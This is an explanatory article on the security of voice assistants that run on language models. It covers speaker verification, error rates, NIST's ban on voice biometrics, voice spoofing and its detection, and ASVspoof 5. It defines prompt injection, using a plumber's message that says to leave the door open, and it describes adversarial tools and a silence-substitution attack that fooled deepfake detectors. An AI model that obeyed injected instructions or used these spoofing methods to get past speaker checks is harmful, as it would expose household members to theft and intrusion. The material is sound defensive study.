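# Security of voice-controlled AI assistants: who is speaking, and whose instructions count

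## How a voice assistant turns sound into action

A voice assistant is a program that takes spoken requests and acts on them, by answering a question, playing a song, sending a message or switching off a light. Apple released Siri with the iPhone 4S in 2011, and its current rivals include Amazon's Alexa+, Google's Gemini and the voice mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes early spoken dialogue systems as passing a request through separate stages and mostly working within narrow domains. Current assistants put a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue and answer it, between the speech and the action. Users can phrase a request however they like, and the assistant can meet it by drawing on emails, messages and web pages, most of them written by other people.

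Before a voice assistant acts, it has to check that it has identified the speaker correctly. It also has to check whether the instructions it is about to follow come from that person, or from a message, web page or recording that the person only wanted it to process.

### What assistants do for their users in late 2026

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt Siri, in June, and Apple's newsroom lists its release date as 14 September. Siri AI searches the user's messages, emails and photos. In one of Apple's examples, a driver asks which trailhead a friend suggested, and Siri finds the answer in what the friend wrote. Siri AI also answers questions about what is on the screen, fetches information from the web and acts across apps, for instance by drafting an email or editing and sharing photos. In the United States, its camera mode can split a restaurant bill through Apple Cash, Apple's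 payment service.

Alexa+ works with a longer list of outside services. According to Amazon, it controls smart-home products, books restaurant tables, and orders groceries and takeaway food. Amazon also said at launch that it would navigate websites by itself to complete errands such as getting an oven fixed. Users can also give it documents. Amazon's *Ready to meet the new Alexa?* suggests emailing it a school newsletter and then asking whether any dates clash with the family calendar.

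Google's Gemini can also carry out tasks in apps on Android phones. Jacobs, in *Google ships the AI assistant Apple promised but hasn't delivered*, describes a recorded demonstration in which Gemini followed a family group chat about dinner, worked out who wanted what and prepared an order in a delivery app. The user then reviewed the order and confirmed it by hand. The feature began as a beta, limited to a few food-delivery and ride-hailing apps.

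Most of this is the makers' own advertising, which does not show how often the tasks succeed. The list still matters for security, because someone else can try to use a capability even if it works only most of the time.

### A household with one assistant

Unlike a phone, which usually has one owner, a kitchen speaker has several users, so its makers have had to decide what each of them can do. Apple's HomePod, a smart speaker, can recognise the voices of up to six household members, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*. Members who also turn on a setting called Personal Requests can have the speaker read and send messages, make calls and check the calendar. Guests can still play music, set timers and ask for the weather. HomeView, a home hub with a screen that Apple began selling on 13 November 2026, works similarly. KSL's *Apple's HomeView brings personalized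 Siri to smart home* reports that it recognises up to six voices and faces, and that anyone in the room can use the weather and thermostat controls. FutureFive's *Apple launches HomeView smart home screen with Siri AI* (2026) notes that it also locks doors by voice.

Suppose two adults and a child share an assistant that can read messages aloud, send money and unlock the front door, and that guests come and go. Each adult may do all three, but only with their own messages and bank account. The child may hear her own messages and unlock the door, but may not send money. Guests may do none of the three, but they can ask for music. One of the adults says, "Read me the plumber's message and pay him what he's asking." Carrying out this ordinary request involves nearly every part of the system.

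### From the microphone to the spoken reply

The microphone turns sound pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second. Under the sampling theorem, the converter must sample at no less than twice the highest frequency in a signal to preserve it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) apply this rule in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*. They place human speech below 10 kHz, so 20,000 samples a second is enough. Software then filters out interference, cuts the stream into short overlapping frames and computes for each frame a list of numbers describing which frequencies are strong. At this stage, one signal contains the adult's voice, the kettle and a radio in the next room.

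A small detector runs continuously on that signal to detect the *wake word*, a phrase such as "Hey Siri" that opens a session. The detector makes mistakes. Li and colleagues report that Siri began transcribing after other people nearby said "Are you serious?" or "a series of". Assistants can therefore run further checks, such as *device-directed speech detection*, which estimates whether the speaker was addressing the assistant or another person. Some systems run this check on the audio before transcribing it. SELMA, a research model cited in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), handles wake-word detection, device-directed speech detection and transcription within a single language model.

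The assistant also has to detect when the request ends. Pauses are an unreliable sign of this because people hesitate mid-sentence, so newer detectors take into account whether the words so far form a complete thought.

The next step, speaker recognition, is optional and matches the voice to a person. In one form, *speaker verification*, the system tests whether a voice sample matches the enrolled voice of one claimed person. In the other, *speaker identification*, it decides which of several enrolled people, if any, produced the sample. For the plumber's bill, the assistant needs this step to determine whose messages to open and whose account to charge.

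Speaker recognition and transcription use the same audio signal but keep different information from it. As Li and colleagues point out, a transcription system is designed to remove the differences between speakers, so that a word is transcribed the same way whoever says it. A speaker recognition system keeps those differences and averages over the words.

The language model then receives the request, as text or some form of sound, along with standing instructions from the maker, the recent conversation, and perhaps notes saved from earlier sessions. Parts of this work may happen on the device and parts on a server, and Apple runs models in both places. The model has to work out from the adult's request that it needs the plumber's message first, and it produces a *tool call*, a structured request that makes other software act. The messaging software returns the text of the message, which is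 added to the rest of the model's input. The amount in the message is eighty pounds. The model then sends a second tool call to the payment software, with fields for the recipient and the amount.

Xu and colleagues define the *commitment boundary* as the point where a provisional reading of speech becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request that other software can execute. Before that point the assistant can freely revise its reading, but afterwards a correction may arrive too late. Some systems start interpreting while the user is still talking, so a user who says "pay him eighty, no, wait, sixty" may cross the boundary halfway through the sentence. The end of speech and the moment of commitment are easy to confuse in such systems, but they are separate events and a designer can keep them apart. Xu and colleagues also distinguish between steps that an assistant may report simply as "Done!"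 Choosing a payment tool does not execute it, executing it does not prove that the bank balance changed, and a changed balance does not prove that the right person got the money.

Finally, a speech synthesiser turns the model's answer into sound. The loudspeaker plays the plumber's words into the same kitchen where the microphone is listening, so some systems need a detector to avoid mistaking their own playback for a user interrupting.

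### Transcript or sound

Designs differ most in whether the language model receives speech as text or as sound. In a *cascaded pipeline*, a speech recogniser transcribes the speech and a text model works on the transcript. An *audio-language model* takes sound directly as input. Wang and colleagues describe two ways to build an audio-language model. In one, used by SALMONN and Qwen-Audio, an encoder turns the sound into lists of continuous values, and a small trained adaptor converts these into a form the language model can process alongside words. In the other, used by SpeechGPT, AudioPaLM and Moshi, the system converts sound into discrete units from a fixed inventory, which the model processes in sequence, much as it does pieces of text.

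A cascade produces a record at each stage. If the assistant pays the wrong sum, an engineer can check the transcript to see whether the recogniser wrote "eighty" for "eighteen" or the language model misread a correct transcript. Software can also inspect the transcript before it reaches the model. According to Xu and colleagues, the drawbacks are that delay builds up across the stages, errors pass from one stage to the next, and intonation and overlapping speech are lost. Some older systems reduced the effect of errors by passing on several candidate transcripts with their probabilities instead of just one.

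A plain transcript also doesn't record whose voice it was. "Send eighty pounds to the plumber" produces the same text whether an adult, the child or a television says it. A cascade that needs to know the speaker must run speaker recognition alongside the transcriber and attach the result as a label. Its designers must decide carefully how much of the transcript each label covers, because if the adult starts a sentence and the child finishes it, a single label will be wrong for part of it.

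An audio-language model receives the words, the speaker's voice, the tone and the background noise in one input, including information that a transcript would discard. It can in principle take account of the fact that a request came in a child's voice or that a radio was playing. But a model that can pick up differences between voices has not necessarily checked the speaker's identity by comparing the voice with an enrolled sample and applying a threshold. The design also makes the system somewhat harder to inspect, since there may be no written intermediate step to read, and the problem grows when the same model both interprets the speech and chooses the tools. Moshi processes the user's speech and its own in parallel, so it can listen while it talks, and also produces an internal stream of text. According to Xu and colleagues, this text makes the model somewhat easier to inspect, though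 it does not show the whole process leading to an action.

Many products mix the two designs. For example, an audio-language model may handle the conversation while a separate recogniser produces a transcript for the record. Security depends on which component receives the sound, which receives only text, and what information passes between them.

### Who may ask, and whose words count

In security engineering, a *principal* is a person or organisation on whose behalf the assistant may act. The two adults and the child are principals with different powers, and a guest is a principal only for playing music. The plumber is not a principal, although the assistant reads his message and sends him money.

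*Authentication* is the check that a party is who it claims to be. When HomePod fails to recognise a voice, it may ask who is speaking, and the user can answer with a name. Apple says that for some requests it also sends a notification to the user's iPhone so that the user can authenticate there. The spoken name is a claim, and the step on the phone tests it. *Authorization* comes afterwards and is the decision whether a given principal may have a given action carried out. Even when the assistant correctly identifies the child as the speaker, it should still refuse her request to send money.

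The other three terms concern the words themselves. *Provenance* is the record of where a piece of data or an instruction came from, for example "spoken in the kitchen at 8:05, voice matched to the first adult" or "text message from the plumber's number". *Authority* is the right of a source to have its instructions followed. *Untrusted content* is material that the assistant processes but whose author has no such right. The plumber's message is untrusted in this sense even though it may be entirely honest and the assistant needs the sum in it to do what the adult asked. If the message also said "and leave the front door open for me", that instruction would have no authority, however reasonable it sounded, unless one of the adults adopted it.

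Wang and colleagues put provenance and authority in a separate stage between sensing the sound and reasoning about it, arguing that perceiving speech correctly does not establish where it came from or whether it may direct the assistant. In the kitchen, a false voice picked up by the microphone may be a recording or a synthetic copy of one of the adults. It takes effect at speaker recognition, where the assistant attributes the request to the wrong person, and the later stages then work as designed but rely on that mistaken identity.

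Foreign instructions can arrive as text or speech. Written ones enter after speaker recognition has finished, when the language model receives text from the messaging software or a web search along with the user's request. Planting instructions in such text is called *prompt injection*. Spoken ones come through the microphone or in an audio file, from a voice message, a video or a radio. In a cascade they reach the language model as a transcript, and in an audio-language model as part of the sound. Either kind can also take effect later if the assistant saves it to memory. A line saved from the plumber's message may return to the model weeks later, in a session that one of the adults opened with a genuine voice.

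## How an assistant checks who is speaking

When one of the adults says, "Hey Siri, read me the plumber's message," the wake-word detector and the speech recogniser respond as they would to anyone's voice, and only speaker recognition has to identify the speaker.

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) describes speaker identification and speaker verification as related tasks with different uses. A phone with one owner only needs verification, because the claimed identity is always the same. A kitchen speaker with six enrolled voices usually receives no claim of identity, so it has to compare the sample with all six and find the closest match. Because the person talking may be a guest, it must then decide whether that match is close enough, which is the same test as in verification. Apple lets a HomePod user open a request with "This is" and a name, which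 gives the system a claim that it could test directly.

### Enrolment, embedding and score

A user first has to *enrol*, which means recording speech that the system uses to compute a reference for their voice. Google asks people who use Voice Match, its voice recognition feature, to enrol separately for each language they speak to the assistant.

*Beyond Wake Words*, by Hernández Acosta, Reinhardt and colleagues, describes a smart-speaker prototype from 2024. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and passes a command to Amazon's Alexa service only after checking the voice locally. The software converts the recording to a single channel with 16,000 samples a second. For each short stretch of sound, it computes 40 numbers, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarise how the energy is spread across frequencies on a scale that roughly follows human hearing.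 A neural network then condenses the whole sequence into one list of 128 numbers, the *speaker embedding*. Long and short sentences both produce 128 numbers, so the software can compare their embeddings directly.

The network has to learn which features of the sound belong to the speaker and which belong to the words or the room. The researchers trained it on triplets of recordings, two from one person and one from somebody else, adjusting the network so that the embeddings of the first two moved closer together and the third moved away from them. The training set held 360 hours of clean English speech from 921 people. People who enrol later do not need to be among them, because the network has learned how voices differ in general and enrolment only stores one more embedding.

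When a new command comes in, the software computes its embedding and compares it with the stored one, using the *cosine similarity*:

$$\text{score}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

**a** is the stored embedding and **b** is the new one. The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out each embedding's length as a vector, so only its direction affects the score. With two numbers instead of 128, a stored embedding of (3, 4) and a new one of (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the new embedding were (4, −3), the products would cancel and the score would be 0. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a score near 1 makes it more likely that the same person produced both recordings. Converting a score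 to a probability also requires knowing how often other people reach the same score and how often other people speak to the device, so a score of 0.96 does not mean a 96% chance that the speaker is the same.

Two recordings of the same person almost never give identical embeddings, because a cold, a running tap or a few extra steps from the microphone will change the numbers. The system therefore accepts any sample that scores at or above a *threshold*, for example 0.70, and treats anything lower as an unknown voice.

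### The wake phrase or the whole command

A *text-dependent* check compares the user saying a fixed phrase with earlier recordings of the same phrase. A *text-independent* check works on whatever the person says. Li and colleagues list a third kind, *text-prompted* checking, in which the system supplies the words for the speaker to repeat. A fixed phrase has the same sounds each time, so most differences between two recordings come from the speaker or the surroundings. This helps when the phrase lasts only about a second.

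The wake word is an obvious place to check the speaker's voice, since every request begins with it. According to Hernández Acosta and colleagues, smart speakers mostly authenticated users on the wake word alone. Even if the system correctly matches that word to the owner's voice, someone else can make the request that follows. An attacker could play a recording of the owner saying the wake word, then ask for the bank balance in a different voice. Someone standing next to the owner doesn't need a recording, because they can wait for the owner to say the wake word and then make a request before the owner does.

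The prototype closes this gap by computing the embedding from the whole command. This adds some delay, because the software cannot finish the check until the person has finished speaking, and an assistant that begins to interpret a request halfway through may have started work by then. Because the embedding summarizes the whole command, a few words from a second speaker at the end of a long sentence may not change it much. The check also cannot detect a recorded or cloned voice that speaks the entire command, because the voice matches throughout.

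### Two kinds of error

A system's *false acceptance rate* is the share of other people's attempts that it accepts as the claimed person's, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of the right person's attempts that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. The value at which the two rates are equal is called the *equal error rate*. It is useful for ranking systems because it summarizes the trade-off in one number, but a product seldom has a reason to operate at that threshold. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US government's standards institute, observe that operators of biometric systems usually choose a threshold with few false acceptances, since a rejected user can try again or log in another way.

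Neither rate answers the question that matters to the household, which is how likely it is that an *accepted* request came from the wrong person. That also depends on how many requests come from other people in the first place. Let *s* be the share of requests made by someone other than the claimed person, *α* the false acceptance rate and *β* the false rejection rate. Then

$$P(\text{wrong person}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{s\,\alpha}{s\,\alpha+(1-s)(1-\beta)}$$

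Suppose, using invented figures, that the kitchen assistant receives 10,000 requests for the first adult's messages and payments, 9,000 from her and 1,000 from her partner, the child, guests or the television. With a false acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 5%, it accepts 8,550 of her requests and 10 of the others. Of the 8,560 accepted requests, 10 (0.12%) came from someone else.

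The next table keeps the same 10,000 requests and moves the threshold.

| Threshold | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Her own requests refused | Other people's requests accepted | Chance that an accepted request was someone else's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 90 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 0.60 | 3% | 3% | 270 | 30 | 0.34% |
| 0.70 | 1% | 5% | 450 | 10 | 0.12% |
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 20% | 1,800 | 1 | 0.014% |

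This hypothetical system has an equal error rate of 3%. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 prevents nine wrong acceptances but causes the system to refuse the owner 1,350 more times. Nobody would accept that trade-off for playing a playlist, but it might be reasonable for a bank transfer, which is an argument for setting the threshold by action rather than once for the whole device.

The share of requests that come from other speakers matters just as much. With the threshold back at 0.70, the chance that an accepted request came from the wrong person would rise from 0.12% to 1.0% if half of the requests came from other people, and to 8.7% if nine in ten did. When the first adult is out of the house, every request that the assistant accepts as hers comes from someone else, however accurate the system is, and a thief or prankster can choose to act then.

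The rate of wrong acceptances also depends on who the other people are, which an average doesn't show. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 requests from others come from the adult's sister, who sounds like her and passes one time in five, while everyone else passes at the usual 1%. The assistant then accepts 48 wrong requests instead of 10. Enrolling more voices also makes false matches more likely. If the assistant compares a guest's voice with six profiles, and each comparison has an independent 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is close to 6%.

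Base rates also affect how published results should be read. To test the prototype, Hernández Acosta and colleagues used recordings of people reading the same short English passage. They treated its first sentence as the wake word, enrolled speakers using the first three quarters of the rest, and used the last quarter as the command. In each run they drew 20 people at random from 579 native speakers, enrolled ten, and combined wake words and commands from different people. They report that the system was 99% accurate and accepted 95% of genuine commands (its recall), and that 93% of the commands it accepted were genuine (its precision), so about 7% of accepted commands came from the wrong person.

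That figure is much higher than the 0.12% in the example, mostly because of the mix of speakers in the test. For every 100 genuine commands, the system accepted 95 and rejected 5, and it also accepted about 7 false ones, making about 12 errors in total. For the overall accuracy to be 99%, those 12 errors must be spread over some 1,200 trials, of which about 1,100 were false commands. If the researchers used the standard definitions, the false acceptance rate was therefore around 0.6%. In a home where nine in ten requests are genuine, roughly one in a thousand requests accepted by the same system would be false.

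Results would probably be worse in a real kitchen, because the people in these recordings spoke into professional microphones in a laboratory, and random strangers' voices differ more than those of one family. The researchers also tested 17 people giving German commands and found that precision fell as the group got larger, which fits the calculation for the guest and the six profiles.

### What the makers use voice recognition for

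When a Google speaker recognises a user's voice, it gives access to their calendar, commute and other personal results, and selects their music and video accounts. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* explains that a guest who asks for music gets it from the account of the first person who set up the feature. The page also advises homes with more than six members to give priority to people who need specific controls, such as children. Recognition can therefore restrict users as well as give them access. If the device fails to recognise a child, it may not apply the child's restrictions, so a stricter matching threshold is not necessarily safer.

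Alexa's counterpart is called voice ID. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* lists personal messages, calendar entries and reminders among its uses, along with an option to let only recognised household members place orders. Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* excludes Amazon Pay transactions and digital purchases such as Kindle books from that option. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires developers whose software unlocks a car through Alexa to ask the user for a PIN or a one-time password.

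On the HomePod, voice recognition also gives users their own music and is one of the conditions for controlling secure accessories. Apple suggests that a household with the same voice enrolled under two accounts may have to turn recognition off for one of them. Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests* says that a user's iPhone or iPad shows a notification whenever the HomePod has fulfilled one of their Personal Requests. The notification comes too late to stop a false acceptance, but it lets the owner notice one unless she has turned such notifications off.

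Google and Apple have at times acknowledged the limits of voice recognition. On an older help page, Google warned that someone with a voice like the user's might be able to send an email or view the calendar, and recommended that concerned users turn off personal results. GearBrain quotes earlier wording from Apple's website saying that Siri might have trouble telling apart children or people with similar voices. When Google withdrew a feature that let people unlock their phones by voice, Android Authority reported that Google had warned users in a pop-up that a similar voice or a recording could unlock the device. TechSpot found the same warning on the set-up screen when Google tested voice confirmation for purchases in 2020. Google limited the amount per purchase and the number of uses per day. According to GeekWire, Amazon scientist Nikko Strom said in 2018 that voice recognition was not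 perfect and that he did not expect the company to enable it for large transfers between banks.

The current help pages on Voice Match, voice ID and HomePod omit these warnings and give no error rates, so a buyer who reads only those pages would not learn that a recording could be a problem. Recognition has probably improved since 2018, but voice cloning has improved too. A buyer can learn more from the makers' restrictions. Google no longer lets users unlock a phone by voice, and Amazon requires a PIN for the car.

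### The American rule against voice

The NIST guidelines set out how people should prove their identity to US government services online. The July 2025 text states that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." NIST's *Change Log* lists this prohibition among the changes since the document first appeared.

An agency may use other biometrics, such as a face or a fingerprint, but only together with a physical device that the person has, and it must always offer a non-biometric alternative. The system must falsely match no more than one in 10,000 impostors in every demographic group, and should falsely reject fewer than 5% of genuine users. At those rates, about one accepted request in 85,500 would be wrong in the kitchen example. But the 1 in 10,000 limit applies to *zero-effort* impostors, the standard's term for people who present their own face or finger without trying to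 imitate anyone. For deliberate imitations, the guidelines recommend an acceptance rate below 7%. A system could meet both figures while accepting imitations up to 700 times as often as ordinary impostors, so a buyer can learn little about attacks from a low false acceptance rate measured on cooperative volunteers.

NIST's ban on voice appears in the passage on *presentation attacks*, which are attempts to fool a sensor with a recording, a mask or some other imitation. NIST gives no separate reason there for singling out voice, but its general reasons for distrusting biometrics apply. The false match rate does not account for active impersonation. Biometric characteristics are not secrets, and others can often obtain them online or without consent, for example by copying a voice from a video or voicemail greeting. A user also cannot replace a copied voice as they would a leaked password.

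NIST's rule does not bind makers of home speakers, but its reasons still apply when a speaker uses voice recognition to decide who hears a private message or who may place an order. The voice is then an authenticator, whatever the feature is called. Makers could fairly say that most of what they do with voice is personalisation, such as choosing a playlist. A mistake there does little harm, and asking for a PIN before every song would be unreasonable.

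### What a match establishes

A match is evidence about the source of a sound. If the request to pay the plumber scores 0.85 against the first adult's profile, she is probably the person speaking, though how probable this is depends on the error rates and on who else is around. A good recording of her would score just as high.

Even when the voice is hers and live, she may not have meant to give an order. She could be reading the plumber's message aloud to her partner, or joking about his prices within range of the microphone. NIST treats intent as a separate requirement, *authentication intent*, and notes that presenting a biometric does not always establish it. A phone's front camera may capture the user's face while she is doing something else, so in such cases the guidelines require an explicit act such as pressing a button. A microphone that is always listening has the same problem,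 and a wake word only partly solves it because detectors sometimes respond to other phrases.

Nor can a similarity score settle permission: a score of 0.95 against the child's own profile does not entitle her to send money.

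## False voices and how they are detected

*Spoofing* means presenting a recorded, synthetic, converted or manipulated voice so that speaker verification accepts the wrong source. Playing the kitchen assistant a recording of the first adult saying "pay the plumber eighty pounds" would be an example. The usual defence is a second detector, the *spoofing countermeasure*, which decides whether speech comes from a live human or from a recording or a generator. Researchers call genuine human speech *bona fide*. A countermeasure does not check who is speaking, so a guest talking live should pass it, and the verifier must then reject the guest.

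### Four kinds of false voice

| Kind | What the attacker needs | What it deceives |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A recording of the victim saying usable words, and a loudspeaker near the microphone | The verifier, because the voice is real, and any countermeasure that responds only to signs of synthesis |
| Speech synthesis | A sample of the victim's voice, and the text to speak | The verifier, and the countermeasure if the software leaves few traces |
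| Voice conversion | A sample of the victim's voice, and another person's speech to convert | The same two stages, with the timing and intonation of a real speaker |
| Adversarial manipulation | A false voice to start from, and the target detector or a similar one to tune it against | The verifier, the countermeasure or both, depending on what the attacker tuned against |

Replay needs the least skill, but the attacker can only use words the victim has said. A text-prompted check, in which the system chooses the words, therefore stops most replays. It does little against synthesis, which can produce any sentence, or against conversion, where an accomplice speaks the prompted words and software changes the voice to sound like the victim's.

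Synthesizing a particular person's voice takes much less recorded speech than it used to. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) describes the first ASVspoof challenge, a public competition in detecting false voices held in 2015, where one synthesis method adapted to its target speaker from 20 utterances. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few seconds of speech are now enough, that people can use public toolkits without special expertise, and that listeners can no longer tell the best synthetic speech from real speech.

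Adversarial manipulation alters a clip to shift a detector's score. The latest ASVspoof challenge used two such methods. Malafide filters the sound to mislead the countermeasure, and Malacopula alters it to mislead the verifier. An attacker can apply both to the same clip. Commands too high-pitched for people to hear instead target the speech recogniser and need not resemble anyone's voice.

### Traces left by synthesis

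Most current countermeasures have two parts. The front end is a large speech model, such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, that has learned the general patterns of speech from many unlabelled recordings. It turns each stretch of about 20 milliseconds into a list of numbers. The back end is a smaller network, trained on recordings labelled as genuine or false, that reduces those lists to one score. Developers usually add noise, echo and compression to the training recordings so that the network does not misclassify genuine speech as false because of a poor microphone. The system then compares the score with a threshold, as in verification.

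The score does not show what the decision was based on. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) examined three detectors that shared a front end and had equal error rates between 3.98% and 5.26%. They calculated how much each moment of a recording raised or lowered the score, and three researchers listened to the decisive moments in 100 recordings. AASIST relied largely on the gaps between words and treated unusually clean silence as a sign of a fake. CA-MHFA responded to individual speech sounds, especially "s", and SLS responded to abrupt word endings and missing frequency bands. Natural breathing pushed all three towards "genuine", so a generator that imitates breaths well can mislead them.

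The researchers then tested these findings by replacing most of the front end's output for each silence with the average for genuine silences. At their old thresholds, AASIST accepted 99.99% of the fakes and SLS 47%, while CA-MHFA hardly changed. The attack altered numbers inside the detector, so nobody could carry it out by playing audio through a loudspeaker. AASIST's scores had all moved to one side of the old threshold, but they could still separate fakes from genuine speech, with an equal error rate of 5.08% at a new threshold. A detector in a product has to use a threshold set in advance, so a shift like this would matter there even if the equal error rate barely changed.

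### Signs of a loudspeaker

A replayed recording of the adult contains no traces of synthesis, so *liveness detection* relies on the physics of sound production instead. Void, a detector that Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues published in 2020, looked for the distortion that loudspeakers add. A live voice has most of its power at low frequencies, while a loudspeaker tends to spread the power more evenly. Void described that spread with a small set of features, which made it fast enough for a phone or a smart speaker. Its equal error rate was 0.3% on its developers' own recordings and 11.6% on a public collection made with other people's equipment.

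Detectors trained on simulated rooms may also fail in real ones. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) found that countermeasures could detect some replays in real rooms but handled the differences between simulated and real acoustics poorly.

Liveness detection is especially useful for a home speaker because a cloned voice has to come out of a loudspeaker to reach the microphone. A good loudspeaker detector would therefore catch synthetic and converted voices as well as replays, whatever software produced them. It doesn't help when an attacker feeds audio directly into a phone call or an app. It would also reject the adult if she called home and gave her order over a speakerphone, even though she would be speaking live.

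### Joining the countermeasure to the verifier

In a *cascade*, the request must pass one check and then the other. In *score fusion*, the system combines the two scores with a formula and applies a single threshold to the result. A *three-class model* uses the enrolled sample and the new one to estimate whether the new one is from the claimed person, from another live person, or spoofed.

Fusion goes wrong if the formula is a plain average. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, start from the costs of each mistake. The system should accept only if the expected cost of refusing the right person exceeds the expected cost of accepting another person or a spoof. Taking all three mistakes as equally costly, they arrive at this combined score:

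$$s=-\log\left[(1-\rho)\,e^{-\ell_v}+\rho\,e^{-\ell_c}\right]$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the log of the ratio of the recording's likelihood if the claimed person spoke it live to its likelihood if another person did. The term $\ell_c$ is the same log ratio with a spoof in place of the other person, and $\rho$ is the share of spoofs among the requests the system should refuse.

A good clone of the first adult's voice might score $\ell_v=6$ because it matches her very well, but $\ell_c=-2$ because it contains some traces of synthesis. A system that averages the two scores would get 2 and, with its threshold at zero, accept the clone. With $\rho=0.5$, the formula above gives −1.3, so the system refuses. The exponentials let the worse of the two scores dominate, so a close voice match cannot make up for evidence of synthesis. On ASVspoof 5 data, Kurnaz and colleagues found that non-linear fusion consistently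 beat linear fusion.

Several leading entries in that challenge used cruder rules to the same effect. One took the lower of the two scores, and another raised the countermeasure's score to the thousandth power before multiplying it by the verifier's. If scores run from 0 to 1, a countermeasure score of 0.99 becomes 0.00004, so any real doubt that the speech is genuine leads to rejection.

*Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model whose separate outputs show whether a voice was refused as the wrong speaker or as a false voice. A household assistant could use this to ask a guest for a name but warn the owner about a clone. An operator can also change the assumed frequency of spoofs without retraining the model. Compared with an existing single-score system built on the same network, the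 model roughly halved the error cost on SpoofCeleb, a collection based on celebrity recordings, but did slightly worse on ASVspoof 5.

### Two gates in the kitchen

Suppose, again with invented figures, that somebody plays 1,000 cloned requests to the kitchen assistant. The verifier accepts 400 of them as the first adult, and the countermeasure classifies 50 as live speech. If the two errors are independent, the verifier accepts 40% of those 50, so 20 clones (2%) pass both checks.

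With this protection, the assistant also refuses more of the adult's genuine requests. The verifier refuses 5% of them at the threshold of 0.70 used in the earlier example, and the countermeasure refuses 4%. If these errors are independent too, both checks accept 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2% of her genuine requests, and the assistant refuses the other 8.8%.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, because a clone that reproduces the voice very faithfully may also leave fewer traces. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 clones are good and 800 are crude:

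| Clones | Number | Verifier accepts | Countermeasure misses | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 200 | 160 | 40 | 32 |
| Crude | 800 | 240 | 10 | 3 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 50 | 35 |

Each check makes as many errors as before, but 3.5% of the clones now get through. That figure could rise to at most 5%, if the verifier accepted every clone that the countermeasure missed. These averages still understate the danger, because an attacker can choose which clones to play. If the attacker plays only good clones, 16% pass. If the assistant also allows five attempts, each with a new clone that has the same independent chance of passing, at least one succeeds 58% of the time, so limiting attempts may help as much as a better detector.

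Overlapping errors have the opposite effect for the adult. If a heavy cold causes errors in both checks at once, fewer of her requests fail in total, perhaps as few as 5%, but retrying is of little use until she recovers.

Developers also often combine several countermeasures, but correlated errors limit the benefit. When Staněk and colleagues merged their three detectors, the equal error rate fell only from 3.98%, the best single result, to 3.77%. The detectors relied on different cues, but heavily compressed recordings caused errors in all of them.

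### How ASVspoof 5 measures the joint system

An equal error rate cannot summarise a system with three kinds of error, so ASVspoof 5 ranks verification systems by a weighted sum, the *architecture-agnostic detection cost function*, or a-DCF:

$$\text{a-DCF}=1.58\,P_{\text{miss}}+0.16\,P_{\text{other}}+0.84\,P_{\text{spoof}}$$

$P_{\text{miss}}$ is the rate at which the system refuses the right person, $P_{\text{other}}$ the rate at which it accepts other live people, and $P_{\text{spoof}}$ the rate at which it accepts spoofs. The organisers derived the weights by assuming that 94.05% of requests are genuine, 0.95% come from other people and 5% are spoofs, and that a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal. A system that accepted everybody would score 1.

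If the errors are independent and the verifier accepts 1% of other people, the kitchen assistant scores about 0.16, of which 0.14 comes from refusing the adult. The score rises to about 0.27 if the attacker plays only good clones. A household with few guests and no enemies might find the organisers' weights reasonable for playing music, but a bank would probably choose different ones.

Earlier ASVspoof challenges used recordings of about 100 people in studio conditions. For ASVspoof 5, the genuine speech came from nearly 2,000 volunteers who recorded themselves reading audiobooks with their own equipment. The evaluation set contains 16 types of attack, seven of them adversarial, and none of the 16 appears in the training or development data. The organisers also passed part of the evaluation speech through codecs, which compress audio for storage or transmission. These included MP3, telephone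 formats and Encodec, which uses a neural network.

Entrants could compete in detection alone (Track 1), in verification that resists spoofing (Track 2), or in both. In the *closed* condition they could train only on specified data. In the *open* condition they could also use large pre-trained speech models, provided the models had not already processed the evaluation material.

Pre-training made a large difference. Wang, Delgado and colleagues report that the best verification system had an a-DCF of 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.07 in the open one. The next four systems in the open condition scored between 0.11 and 0.14. If all three error rates were equal, 0.28 would correspond to about 11% each and 0.07 to about 2.7%. In detection, the team that won the open condition reported an equal error rate of 2.59%, compared with 14.33% for its closed-condition entry.

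In the closed condition, systems had the most trouble detecting MaryTTS, an old synthesiser that joins pieces of recorded speech, and the least trouble with two modern voice cloners. In the open condition, where systems could use pre-trained models, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks to detect and the hardest was YourTTS, a voice cloner that anyone can download. Malafide and Malacopula raised weighted error scores considerably in the closed condition and much less in the open one. Encodec was the hardest codec in both conditions.

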